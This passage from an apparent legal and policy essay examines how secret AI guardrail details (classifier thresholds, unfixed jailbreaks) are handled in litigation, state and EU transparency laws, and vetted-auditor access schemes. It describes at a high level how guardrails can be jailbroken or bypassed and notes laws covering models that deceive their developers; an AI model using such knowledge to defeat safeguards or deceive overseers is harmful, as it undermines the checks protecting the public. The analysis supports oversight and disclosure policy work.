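The justification needed to seal a document depends on the motion it is attached to. In California's federal courts, good cause is usually enough for a discovery dispute, but a party needs "compelling reasons" if the motion bears on the merits. Federal judges in New York give more weight to the public's claim to access when a document matters more to the decision, and they must make specific findings before sealing it. The authors' order leaves trial exhibits to a separate agreement and stops protecting anything that becomes public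 at trial.

The protection therefore tends to be weakest for the documents that matter most. If a jury has to decide whether ChatGPT should have acted at a score of 50% or 90%, the threshold will very likely become public, though without much harm. A report of an unfixed weakness, offered as proof that the company knew about a danger, is harder to handle. The judge could black out the method and release the date, the recipients and how serious the engineers thought the problem was. In Apple v. Samsung in 2013, a federal appeals court similarly let the companies keep detailed financial figures sealed, partly because the public could follow the case without them.

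Some states limit secrecy even before trial. NHTSA (2016), the US road-safety regulator, notes that Florida forbids protective orders with the "purpose or effect of concealing a public hazard". Texas presumes that discovery documents about a probable danger to public health or safety are open to the public, even if nobody has filed them in court, though a judge can weigh a serious interest in secrecy against that presumption. A chatbot that encourages suicide might well count as a hazard under either rule. Florida's wording seems to give judges little room to keep details of a hazard secret, even when publicity would make it worse.

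### How secrets have got out

One well-documented leak began in March 2012, when a junior lawyer at Quinn Emanuel, the firm defending Samsung against Apple, was working late and failed to black out all of Apple's confidential licence terms in an expert's report, according to the ABA Journal. Quinn Emanuel then put the report on a file server and emailed more than 90 Samsung employees instructions for getting it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Confidential Information*. By December, more than 200 people with no right to see the terms had received them.

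The leak surfaced only because a Samsung executive boasted of what he knew. Fortune's *Samsung faces sanctions over latest dirty trick in Apple case* (2013) reports that on 4 June 2013, more than 14 months after the upload, he told his counterpart at Nokia that he knew the terms of Nokia's licence with Apple, and quoted from them to prove it. An attacker who got hold of a list of unfixed jailbreaks would presumably keep quiet about it.

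Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal ordered Samsung and Quinn Emanuel to pay about $2.04 million in legal fees to Nokia and Apple. He didn't punish the original slip, which the law firm Finnegan says he considered inadvertent, and he wasn't persuaded that Samsung had used the report in its negotiations. Fortune's *Judge sanction for Samsung's leak of Apple secrets is public shaming* (2014) quotes his earlier explanation of why protective orders work: "confidential information remains confidential because counsel and clients alike follow court orders". It is reasonable to rely on that when the readers are law firms with reputations to lose, but it doesn't protect the information from theft.

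Kentucky's attorney general made a simpler mistake in an October 2024 lawsuit accusing TikTok of addicting children. His office blacked out TikTok's internal material in the complaint but left the text underneath. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that Kentucky Public Radio recovered about 30 pages by copying and pasting. A judge then sealed the whole complaint, but MediaPost's *Kentucky AG Leaks TikTok Data About Metrics, Teen Addiction* reports that it was still available on a local news site the following Monday.

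The public learned from this leak that the complaint accused TikTok of internally calling some of its published content-moderation figures "largely misleading", according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. TikTok said that the complaint took outdated documents out of context. If the allegation is right, the confidentiality agreement hid the kind of fact that advocates of disclosure worry about.

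In both cases, the secret leaked through a document that quoted it, with no hacker or dishonest expert involved. A code room can't prevent that kind of leak. A lawyer writing about a guardrail can avoid much of the risk by leaving out the sensitive detail and citing the page where an authorised reader can find it.

Hackers have reached court files and law firms too. In August 2025 the federal judiciary said it was strengthening protection for sensitive documents after sophisticated and persistent attacks on its electronic filing system. News outlets reported that Russia was at least partly responsible. Some courts told lawyers to file sealed documents on paper, a precaution the judiciary had also adopted in January 2021 after an earlier breach.

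This matters for the code room because the authors' order bans electronic copies of source code except those lawyers need for documents that court rules require them to file or serve electronically. An excerpt kept for a year on an offline computer and in a locked cabinet could then enter the electronic filing system under seal. For the most dangerous guardrail secrets, a judge should probably require paper filings.

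Law firms attract hackers because they hold the secrets of many clients. In December 2016, US prosecutors charged three Chinese citizens with breaking into law firms' systems and making more than $4 million by trading on information about upcoming mergers. In October 2025, the Washington firm Williams & Connolly disclosed that hackers had got into some of its lawyers' email accounts. A firm suing an AI developer may be much smaller and spend much less on security.

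These incidents don't show how often protective orders fail. Nobody publishes a count of the documents that stayed secret, and a successful thief may never be detected. The 5% chance of a leak in the break-even calculation was invented, and the record is too incomplete to replace it with a measured figure.

### When lawyers paste evidence into a chatbot

Lawyers, experts and people representing themselves now use AI to read discovery material, which can put a copy on another company's servers. Two federal magistrate judges dealt with this in late March 2026.

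In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas), residents near a chemical plant are suing its past and present owners over emissions. The protective order already limited what the parties could do with confidential documents. On 25 March, Judge Angel Mitchell extended the AI restrictions to everything produced in discovery. Nobody may upload this material to an "open" AI tool, meaning a public one that may learn from what users submit. The parties can still use closed tools.

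The residents pointed out that they could lawfully post the non-confidential documents on a website, so uploading them to a chatbot could hardly be worse. Mitchell wasn't convinced. She thought AI tools could make information available on a new scale, nobody could realistically get it back, and companies would produce fewer documents if they feared wholesale uploads. The owners had offered no statement from a cybersecurity expert, and the comparison with a website is fairly good. Her concern about getting the data back is stronger for documents that later turn out to have been confidential.

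Five days later, Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell took a narrower approach in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026), an employment case brought by a man without a lawyer. Her clause covers only confidential information. Nobody may put it into an AI tool unless a contract stops the provider from "storing or using inputs to train or improve its model" and from passing them on, except where the service requires it. The provider must also delete the information on request, and the user must keep written proof of these terms. Braswell ordered the plaintiff to name any tool he had already used with confidential material. She accepted that her clause would rule out most free and cheap AI tools and that this puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

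Neither order specifies the consequences of breaking its AI rules. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026) calls this an open question, since the usual remedy, getting the material back, may not work once a company has trained a model on it.

The Morgan clause would leave a gap in a case about guardrails. Read literally, it stops a provider from storing inputs to improve a model, but not from storing them to watch for misuse. Anthropic keeps traffic to its strongest models for 30 days partly for that purpose. An expert who asked Claude to analyse OpenAI's unfixed jailbreaks could therefore leave a copy with a competitor for a month, unless Anthropic deleted it sooner at the expert's request. A guardrail order could avoid the problem by allowing only AI tools that run on the offline computer.

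### Curling v. Raffensperger

A protective order can also keep the people who could fix a security flaw from learning about it. Georgia voters sued over the state's voting machines in 2017, and in September 2020 the court let their experts test a Dominion Voting Systems touchscreen machine under a protective order and constant video monitoring. Halderman, a University of Michigan computer scientist, did the testing with Drew Springall of Auburn University. Halderman (2023) says about 12 person-weeks of work revealed flaws in nearly every part exposed to attack. The worst would let someone spread malicious software from a county's central computer to all its touchscreen machines.

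Halderman submitted the report under seal on 1 July 2021. The lawyers for Georgia's secretary of state received it, but Dominion, which made the machine, did not. Judge Amy Totenberg was reluctant to draw public attention to the details, and The Daily Beast reports that she told an election-integrity group to file under seal even its arguments for releasing the report.

In December the court told the parties to share the report with Dominion. The report was 218 days old when Dominion received the unredacted version on 4 February 2022. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had received it two days earlier, and its *Notice* (2022) gives both dates.

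After that, the process was much more like an ordinary repair. CISA confirmed the flaws and published a warning in June 2022, which mattered beyond Georgia because parts of 16 other states used the machine. CISA's *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X* (2022) said that users should reduce the risks as soon as possible, and that CISA had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaws in an election. Dominion wrote an update, which federal officials certified in March 2023. The court released the report in June 2023, with a few redactions that the experts had proposed.

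The seal caused only part of the two-year delay. It accounts for most of the first seven months, when neither the manufacturer nor the agency that warns other states had the report. Georgia then decided not to install the update until after the 2024 presidential election, and no change to a protective order would have prevented that decision.

CISA argued in a February 2022 notice that releasing even a redacted version of the Halderman report before a fix could help attackers. In May 2023, more than a dozen security experts argued for releasing the report in CITP Blog's *Unsealing the Halderman report would be Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure*. They said that Dominion had had enough time, that dozens of people had already read the report, and that election officials needed the details. The two positions are compatible, because a fix existed by the time the experts wrote.

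Dominion also gave an unredacted copy of the sealed report to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation it had hired to respond to it. At the time, the experts couldn't publish their findings. The voters called the disclosure a breach of the court's order, while Dominion said that the order's provision for experts "expressly permitted" it, according to Caulder (2022), in *Ga. Voters Say Dominion Gave Sealed Report To Nonprofit*. Halderman says that MITRE never had access to the machine, and that its finding that the attacks were impractical assumed strict control over Dominion's equipment and software. But people had already stolen and shared Georgia's version of the software after a breach in one county.

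### A clause for reporting flaws

An expert who found a serious jailbreak while working under the authors' order would face a similar problem. Recipients may use protected material "solely for prosecuting, defending, or attempting to settle this litigation". The expert could raise the flaw with OpenAI's lawyers as part of the case, but the order leaves unclear whether helping OpenAI's engineers repair it counts as litigation. No clause allows a report to a government body. The expert would have to persuade the plaintiffs' lawyers to ask the judge for permission, as Halderman's side did.

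News of a flaw may be slow to reach the developer, even though the developer is usually the defendant in a guardrail case. The plaintiffs' lawyers may prefer to save the finding for their expert's report, which could be months away. The developer's lawyers may also be slow to pass it on if they think a repair looks like an admission. Federal evidence rules reduce that worry, because a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove that the product was defective.

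Car-safety lawsuits offer a model. NHTSA found that confidentiality terms often kept people from telling it about dangerous vehicles, and recommended that every protective order in these lawsuits let the parties give safety information to the government. Its sample wording permits disclosure to "governmental entities with an interest in the public safety hazards" at issue. The recommendation isn't binding, though NHTSA had already required Chrysler to use its best efforts to include such a clause in its own cases.

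A guardrail clause needs to name the developer as well, since only the developer can repair its own system. It needs a government body because a jailbreak may also work on other companies' models, just as Georgia's flaws affected other states. In the US, the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests guardrails. A workable version might read:

> Despite any other term of this order, any lawyer or expert who reasonably believes they have found an unrepaired flaw that could lead to serious harm may report it, in enough detail to reproduce it, to the developer's security contact and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Reporting a flaw does not waive any privilege. The developer must acknowledge the report within three days, preserve a working copy of the affected version before changing it, and tell the court when it has repaired the flaw.

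The three-day period is arbitrary, but each of the other terms solves a problem. Plaintiffs might not report at all if they feared that doing so would end the confidentiality of their expert's work. The preserved copy keeps evidence that the guardrail was defective, which a repair could otherwise destroy. Telling the court gives the judge a date after which secrecy is harder to justify.

The clause does add readers, and each of them could leak the flaw. A plaintiff might also threaten a report to pressure a developer into settling. Limiting reports to serious, unrepaired flaws helps with both problems.

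### Neutral experts

A judge could reduce the number of readers by appointing one expert to examine the guardrail for the court. Federal Rule of Evidence 706 allows this, and California's courts have a similar power. In Computer Associates v. Altai, a software copyright case that reached the appeals court in 1992, the trial judge appointed MIT computer scientist Randall Davis to help him understand the two companies' programs.

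The main advantage of having a court-appointed expert assess guardrails is that the plaintiffs might never need to hold the dangerous documents. The expert could also run tests that neither side had designed to suit itself. But Rule 706 requires the expert to tell both sides the findings, and lets either side question the expert under oath and hire its own experts. A plaintiff who dislikes the findings will want to see the evidence behind them. The judge then either orders more disclosure or asks the plaintiff to accept an important conclusion on trust.

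Finding a neutral expert would also be difficult. Most people with the right experience have worked for an AI company, and the paper's definition of a competitor would exclude nearly all of them. The government's testers know the field well, but they depend on developers' cooperation for much of their access, so a grieving family might reasonably object to them. Judges have also tended to appoint neutral experts sparingly. In a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, only about a fifth of responding federal judges had ever appointed one.

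A neutral expert is probably most useful for narrow factual questions. In a case like the Raines', the expert could read the threshold file and the logs and report how many of the 377 flagged messages scored above the level at which the system was supposed to act. If none did, the family would know it has to challenge the threshold itself, and would have good reason to ask for the documents explaining who chose that number and why.

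## Transparency laws and what they let developers redact

A plaintiff can demand guardrail documents only after an injury and a lawsuit, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest developers publish safety documents routinely. The European Union makes developers publish less but show its regulator more. All of these laws let developers withhold details from the public on security grounds. They differ mainly in whether anyone outside the company can read the withheld details.

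### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the law's full text in the AI law database AGORA (*California SB 53*, 2025), these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they test for catastrophic risks, apply protections, secure unreleased weights and respond to incidents. They must also publish a transparency report for each new model that summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

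A risk is catastrophic under SB 53 only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. The Raine family would therefore not have learned anything about ChatGPT's self-harm classifier from the disclosures the law requires.

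Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger. Both kinds of report are exempt from public-records requests, and the office's yearly public report on incidents may contain only anonymised, combined information.

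The definition of an incident covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, certain injuries, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. It doesn't cover a universal jailbreak that a researcher finds and nobody misuses. So a developer probably doesn't have to tell the state about an unfixed weakness, which is the most dangerous kind of information it holds.

SB 53 lets a developer redact published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. These grounds are broader than those in the protective order in the authors' case against OpenAI, which didn't include danger to the public. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

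SB 53 doesn't expressly give anyone the right to read the redacted text. The state's Attorney General, who alone can sue for the penalties of up to $1 million per violation, could presumably subpoena it, but would first need a reason for suspicion. An employee who works on safety risks could supply one, because the law protects such employees when they report violations. Developers must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so a plaintiff might eventually obtain through discovery what neither the public nor the state has seen.

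Earlier proposals were stricter. SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have given California's Attorney General access to each developer's unredacted safety protocol, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that and other provisions to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

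### Leaving things out without redacting them

A developer can often avoid the redaction rules by leaving sensitive details out of the document in the first place. SB 53 requires descriptions of a developer's "approach" and summaries of its assessments. A summary that omits a classifier's threshold contains no redaction, so the developer doesn't have to justify the omission or keep a fuller version.

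The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the law doesn't specify what standards or methods a framework must contain, but requires a company to follow whatever it publishes. A developer that promises to repair every universal jailbreak within seven days breaks the law if it misses that deadline, while a violation would be much harder to prove if it had only promised to "respond promptly."

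Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published an account of its nuclear classifier that gave accuracy figures but not the material behind them. In a transparency report today, the same account would probably count as a summary, so leaving out that material would not be a redaction.

Suppose instead that the law required the full test report. Anthropic would then need a reason for each omission, and the reasons would vary in strength:

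| Withheld item | Best ground under SB 53 | How convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk indicators | National security | Strong, since a nuclear-weapons agency supplied them |
| Prompts that the classifier missed | Public safety | Strong until Anthropic fixes the weakness |
| Prompts that it caught | Public safety | Fairly weak, though they could show what the indicators are |
| Threshold | Trade secret | Weak on security grounds, because attackers can't see live scores |

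No independent reader could check any of this. The National Nuclear Security Administration could check parts of it because it had seen the test results, but it had also helped build the classifier.

The justification for a redaction can contain too little detail to be useful. Anthropic's researchers gave only security as their reason for omitting details from the 2025 classifier paper, so a reader can't tell whether the missing material is a threshold or a list of working attacks. A better note might read, "We removed two pages about an attack that still works, and will publish them after we repair the flaw." This would confirm to attackers that a weakness exists, but most of them would assume that anyway. The public would learn much more, and could later check whether the developer kept its promise to publish.

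### New York and Illinois

As first passed, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a stronger check on redactions. It required developers to publish a safety protocol with "appropriate redactions" and let the state's Attorney General and homeland security division see the unredacted copy on request, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025, but only after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

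The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original text with a version much closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that developers may still redact, for example to protect trade secrets. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York does add a regulator, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules. If the office required frameworks to state, for instance, how many universal jailbreaks testers had found and how long each repair took, companies would have to either publish those figures or redact them. Whether the office can or will require this is uncertain.

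Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent audit requirement, and that penalties under the Illinois law rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

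The auditor may read everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The state also gets a redacted copy, because the Act grants the Attorney General access to the report "with redactions" on request. A private auditor whom the developer chose and paid can therefore read more than the official who enforces the law. The Act gives the state no express right to an unredacted audit report, yet it exempts any that the state holds from public-records requests. The drafters may have expected the Attorney General to obtain unredacted copies through an investigation.

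The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains the redaction rules, so it could report that a developer had redacted more than necessary. But the developer redacts the auditor's report before anyone else reads it. Removing the whole criticism would probably break the Act's ban on misleading statements about compliance, though the developer could still remove the example that made the criticism persuasive.

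The auditor mainly checks whether the developer published what it had to and followed its own framework. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it, so a good audit result wouldn't show that the guardrails work.

### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would require a developer that redacts a published document to send the complete version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

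The bill would require large developers to have a yearly outside compliance audit like the one in Illinois. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years would also need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their protections are adequate. That organisation would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months.

The bill lets the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general object that a redaction in these six-monthly reports is too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide, and may read the full report in private. A redaction that goes beyond the rules could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The procedure doesn't cover the ordinary compliance audits or the frameworks.

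The bill also adds a ground for secrecy that the state laws lack. Developers could redact material to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", a term it doesn't define. Guardrails are risk-prevention mechanisms, so a company could read this as permission to remove almost any description of one, including harmless facts such as how many layers it has. Redactions to the six-monthly reports must be "reasonably necessary" to protect the mechanism, but the clause on frameworks and transparency reports has no such limit.

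The bill could also leave unredacted documents open to release under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law. It exempts the six-monthly assessments and their supporting material, but the exemption doesn't mention the unredacted frameworks and audit reports that the Under Secretary would also receive. The Act's general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information would probably protect most of them, but details of an unfixed jailbreak may not qualify as either. Congress could easily extend the bill's exemption to cover the frameworks and audit reports.

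The bill would displace much of the state legislation if it passed. One clause would bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. Laws that apply to businesses generally would survive, so a suit like the Raines' could presumably continue.

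On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the idea of mandatory independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company supports parts of the bill and had not previously backed a federal audit mandate. OpenAI's endorsement doesn't cover every clause on redaction.

The FRONTIER Act had made little progress by then. It was introduced on 23 July and referred to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In late August a sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was still pushing for a committee to work on the text in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of 17 September, none of the AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

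### The European approach

The EU's AI Act relies less on publication. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure* notes that California makes developers publish information that the EU requires them to give to regulators.

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. For the most capable models, this documentation includes detailed descriptions of red-teaming and of how the system's components fit together. Article 91 lets the Commission demand further information. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers took effect on 2 August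 2026.

Article 78 requires officials and anyone else who applies the Act to keep the trade secrets they obtain confidential, including source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, which they must secure and then delete once they no longer need it. The deletion rule is valuable for guardrails. In the lawsuit authors brought against OpenAI, by contrast, a law firm may keep an expert report in its archive indefinitely.

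Under the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, developers that sign the safety chapter give the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove from these summaries sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards.

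That wording suits guardrails better than the FRONTIER Act's "risk-prevention mechanisms", because it makes redaction depend on whether publishing a detail would make a safeguard less effective. A developer could redact a working jailbreak on that basis, but probably not the number of layers. The Code's weakness is that it requires a published summary only if the public needs one to assess the risk. A developer can argue that the public doesn't, and anyone who disagrees can't see the full report to challenge that argument.

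Giving the AI Office everything also creates a single target, because someone who broke into its files might find the guardrail reports of several competing companies. This is a realistic worry, since hackers have already reached the US federal courts' filing system. An agency could reduce the damage by reading the most dangerous pages on the developer's premises and keeping only its conclusions.

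The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, handles security objections more carefully than any of the American laws. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they cover a chatbot only to the extent that it counts as one of these. Under Article 40, approved researchers can obtain internal data to study systemic risks and whether a company's measures against them work. A company may object that access would create "significant vulnerabilities in the security of their service" or expose confidential information.

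But the company can't simply refuse. It has 15 days to ask the national regulator to change the request, and it must propose another way to provide the data or suggest other data that would serve the purpose. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. If researchers asked for a classifier's logs, for example, the company might offer to run their analysis on its own servers. The company therefore has to explain how it could share data safely, which is usually more helpful than only explaining the risks.

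The same Act requires these companies to publish their risk assessments and audit reports. Under Article 42, they may remove material that would make their service vulnerable, undermine public security or harm users. If they do, they must send the complete reports to the regulator and the Commission, with their reasons for removing the material.

The laws and the bill compare as follows.

| Law | Public | Authorities only | Who can read the redacted parts |
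|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | Nobody by express right |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Broadly as in California | Incident reports | No outside auditor, but a regulator can make rules |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | The auditor |
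| FRONTIER Act (bill) | As in Illinois, plus redacted six-monthly assessments of the largest developers | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and complete documents | Auditors and the Under Secretary |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries, where necessary | Full reports; model access and source code on request | The AI Office |
| EU Digital Services Act | Risk assessments and audit reports | Complete versions, with reasons for removals | The national regulator and the Commission |

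### Whether publication helps attackers

The frameworks and transparency reports these laws require seem mostly unlikely to guide misuse, though developers can object that even summaries do. These documents consist largely of facts that rank near the bottom in value to attackers, such as the existence of a layer, the general policy and the system's overall score. Anthropic already publishes more than this voluntarily.

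A few of the facts that developers must disclose could help attackers slightly. SB 53 requires developers to list the languages a model supports, and an attacker could pick out the rarer ones, where refusals tend to be less reliable. But an attacker could find out almost as quickly whether a model supports a language by asking the chatbot a question in it.

Inconsistent redaction is a more practical danger. A developer may publish a California transparency report, an Illinois audit report and a European summary, with different lawyers redacting each, so a detail redacted from one may appear in another. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping one list of withheld facts and checking every new document against it.

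The objection is stronger against full audit reports, because an auditor who tests guardrails may describe a weakness in enough detail for readers to reproduce it. Such reports need redaction, and someone who can tell whether the redactions are honest needs to review them.

### Whether redaction swallows the duty

Critics of SB 53 say that it largely leaves companies to assess their own compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The advocacy group quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

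Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more positive about SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice. They say the law relies on companies to design and disclose their safety practices and empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims. They present it as a first step that produces evidence for later laws, and point out that New York and Illinois have already followed its example.

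The text of SB 53 supports the critics' point about verification. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives summaries, but the law doesn't let it test a model, inspect a classifier or read what a developer has redacted. An official who doubts a published error rate has no routine way to check it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues partly agree, saying that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and get enough information about serious incidents.

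They also treat the level of detail in frameworks as something California has yet to decide. That decision may matter more than the redaction clause. If the state accepts frameworks that only say a company "uses classifiers", there will be little to redact. If it expects test methods, dates and error rates, companies will have to publish them or explain in writing why they can't.

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures from 2026, one to develop standards for outside auditors and the other to register them, but neither requires AI developers to hire an auditor.

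The existing laws do some good even without a routine check. A company that redacts dishonestly has to keep the evidence for five years and risks a penalty if an employee reports it. But $1 million per violation is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, which would probably worry more about the publicity.

### Compelled speech

American disclosure laws also face a free-speech objection. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and companies have used it successfully against California.

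In 2022 California required large social-media companies to report to the Attorney General twice a year on how they moderated content. Companies had to disclose whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X Corp., the owner of X (formerly Twitter), sued. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies take positions on politically contested subjects. California settled the following February and agreed not to enforce them.

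Courts are more lenient when a law makes a business publish purely factual, uncontroversial information about its product, such as a list of ingredients. A guardrail's error rate looks like that kind of information. Few people dispute that helping to make a nerve agent is harmful, but many disagree about what counts as disinformation. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, which keeps the law further from ordinary debate.

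But SB 53 requires companies to disclose judgements as well as facts. Alston & Bird, a law firm, points out that the law covers information companies have traditionally kept internal, such as risk assessments and plans for reducing risks. A company might reasonably object to being made to say how dangerous its product is. The firm expected challenges to state AI laws soon after the US Justice Department set up a task force for such litigation in January 2026.

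Sending the assessment to a regulator instead of publishing it may not solve the problem. In NetChoice v. Bonta, decided a few weeks before X Corp.'s case, the same appeals court blocked a California rule that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The court treated the rule as compelled speech even though the state had to keep the assessments confidential. The judges also objected that the rule pressed companies to restrict lawful content. A law about weapons and cyberattacks would be easier to defend, but confidentiality alone wouldn't be enough.

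The appeals court in X Corp.'s case suggested that California could have required less, such as having a company disclose whether it moderates a category without defining it, or provide a sample of removed posts without explaining why it removed them. Neither idea works well for guardrails. The public learns little from knowing that a company has a classifier for biological weapons, and a sample of blocked prompts leaves out the ones that got through. Publishing a sample of the prompts that got through would be far more informative, but it would also give attackers working jailbreaks until the developer fixed the flaws.

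## Audits by vetted testers with graded access

A developer that can't safely publish the prompts that get past its guardrails can still let a few trusted outsiders look for such prompts in private. This is a form of structured access, in which a developer gives vetted outsiders defined, limited use of a system or its documents instead of publishing them. Structured access began as a way to release AI models to customers, and auditors adopted it later.

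### Lending a tool instead of sharing a file

AI researchers used to debate mainly which models, code and findings to publish. Shevlane, in *Structured Access* (2022), points out that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use, so a developer can let people use it without giving them the file. He compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. OpenAI had already done this with GPT-3, an early language model that approved customers used over the internet while the weights stayed on OpenAI's servers.

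Graded access needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who can use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering or copying the system to get around the use controls. Anthropic's rules for Mythos closely fit this description, since organisations must apply for access and never receive the weights.

Shevlane prefers lending access partly because a developer can cancel a login but can't stop someone who has learned a fact from passing it on. He adds that partial disclosure works well for plain facts, such as how many warheads a country has, and badly for instructions, because nobody can write instructions that teach only the good uses. Guardrail information includes both plain facts, such as error rates, which a developer can usually publish, and instructions, such as working jailbreaks.

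Shevlane wrote mostly about customers, but he suggested that researchers could also test a private model without being given a copy. He warned against equating structured access with secrecy or with control by technology companies, since governments could regulate who gets access. Developers still make most of those decisions.

### Matching the access to the question

The table lists six kinds of access that a guardrail auditor might have. The last column applies if someone steals the auditor's login or files.

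| Access | Audit question it answers | Cost of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Can an ordinary customer jailbreak the product, and how often does it refuse harmless requests? | None from the access itself, though any jailbreaks the auditor has found are sensitive |
| Higher limits and no account bans | How well do the live guardrails hold against someone who can keep trying? | The thief can attack freely until the developer cancels the login |
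| Classifier scores | Did the guardrail block an attack comfortably or only just? | Live scores help until the developer cuts them off; saved scores could help someone build an imitation |
| Model with guardrails removed | How dangerous is the help that the guardrails hold back? | The thief gets that help until the developer cancels the login, and keeps any saved answers |
| Design documents | Did the developer test the right things and follow its own policy? | Anything from trivial to severe, depending mainly on whether they describe unfixed weaknesses |
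| Weights | What happens inside the model, and what could it do after retraining? | Permanent loss of every guardrail outside the model |

More access isn't always better, because an auditor who runs the weights on a separate computer learns nothing about account monitoring. To test whether the company bans attackers quickly enough, the auditor needs ordinary accounts that can be banned, and the company's monitoring staff shouldn't know which accounts are the auditor's.

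In Shevlane's terms, the first four kinds of access are loans and the last two are normally handovers. A developer might therefore be wiser to lend an unguarded model for a week than to email a list of unfixed weaknesses, provided it monitors how the login is used and notices a theft quickly. It can also make a handover more like a loan by having auditors read documents or run tests on the developer's machines.

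### Whether auditors need to see inside

At the start of 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading private models could mostly only send prompts and read the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that this access was too limited. They note that Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as examining its inputs and outputs, a claim they call unsubstantiated.

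One of their arguments, that a black-box tester can't study input and output filters separately from the model, applies directly to guardrails. Suppose a chatbot refuses 99 of 100 dangerous requests. From outside, a tester can't tell whether the classifier and the model would each have stopped nearly all of them, or whether the classifier caught all 99 and the model would have answered every one. In the second case, a single bug in the classifier could let all 99 through.

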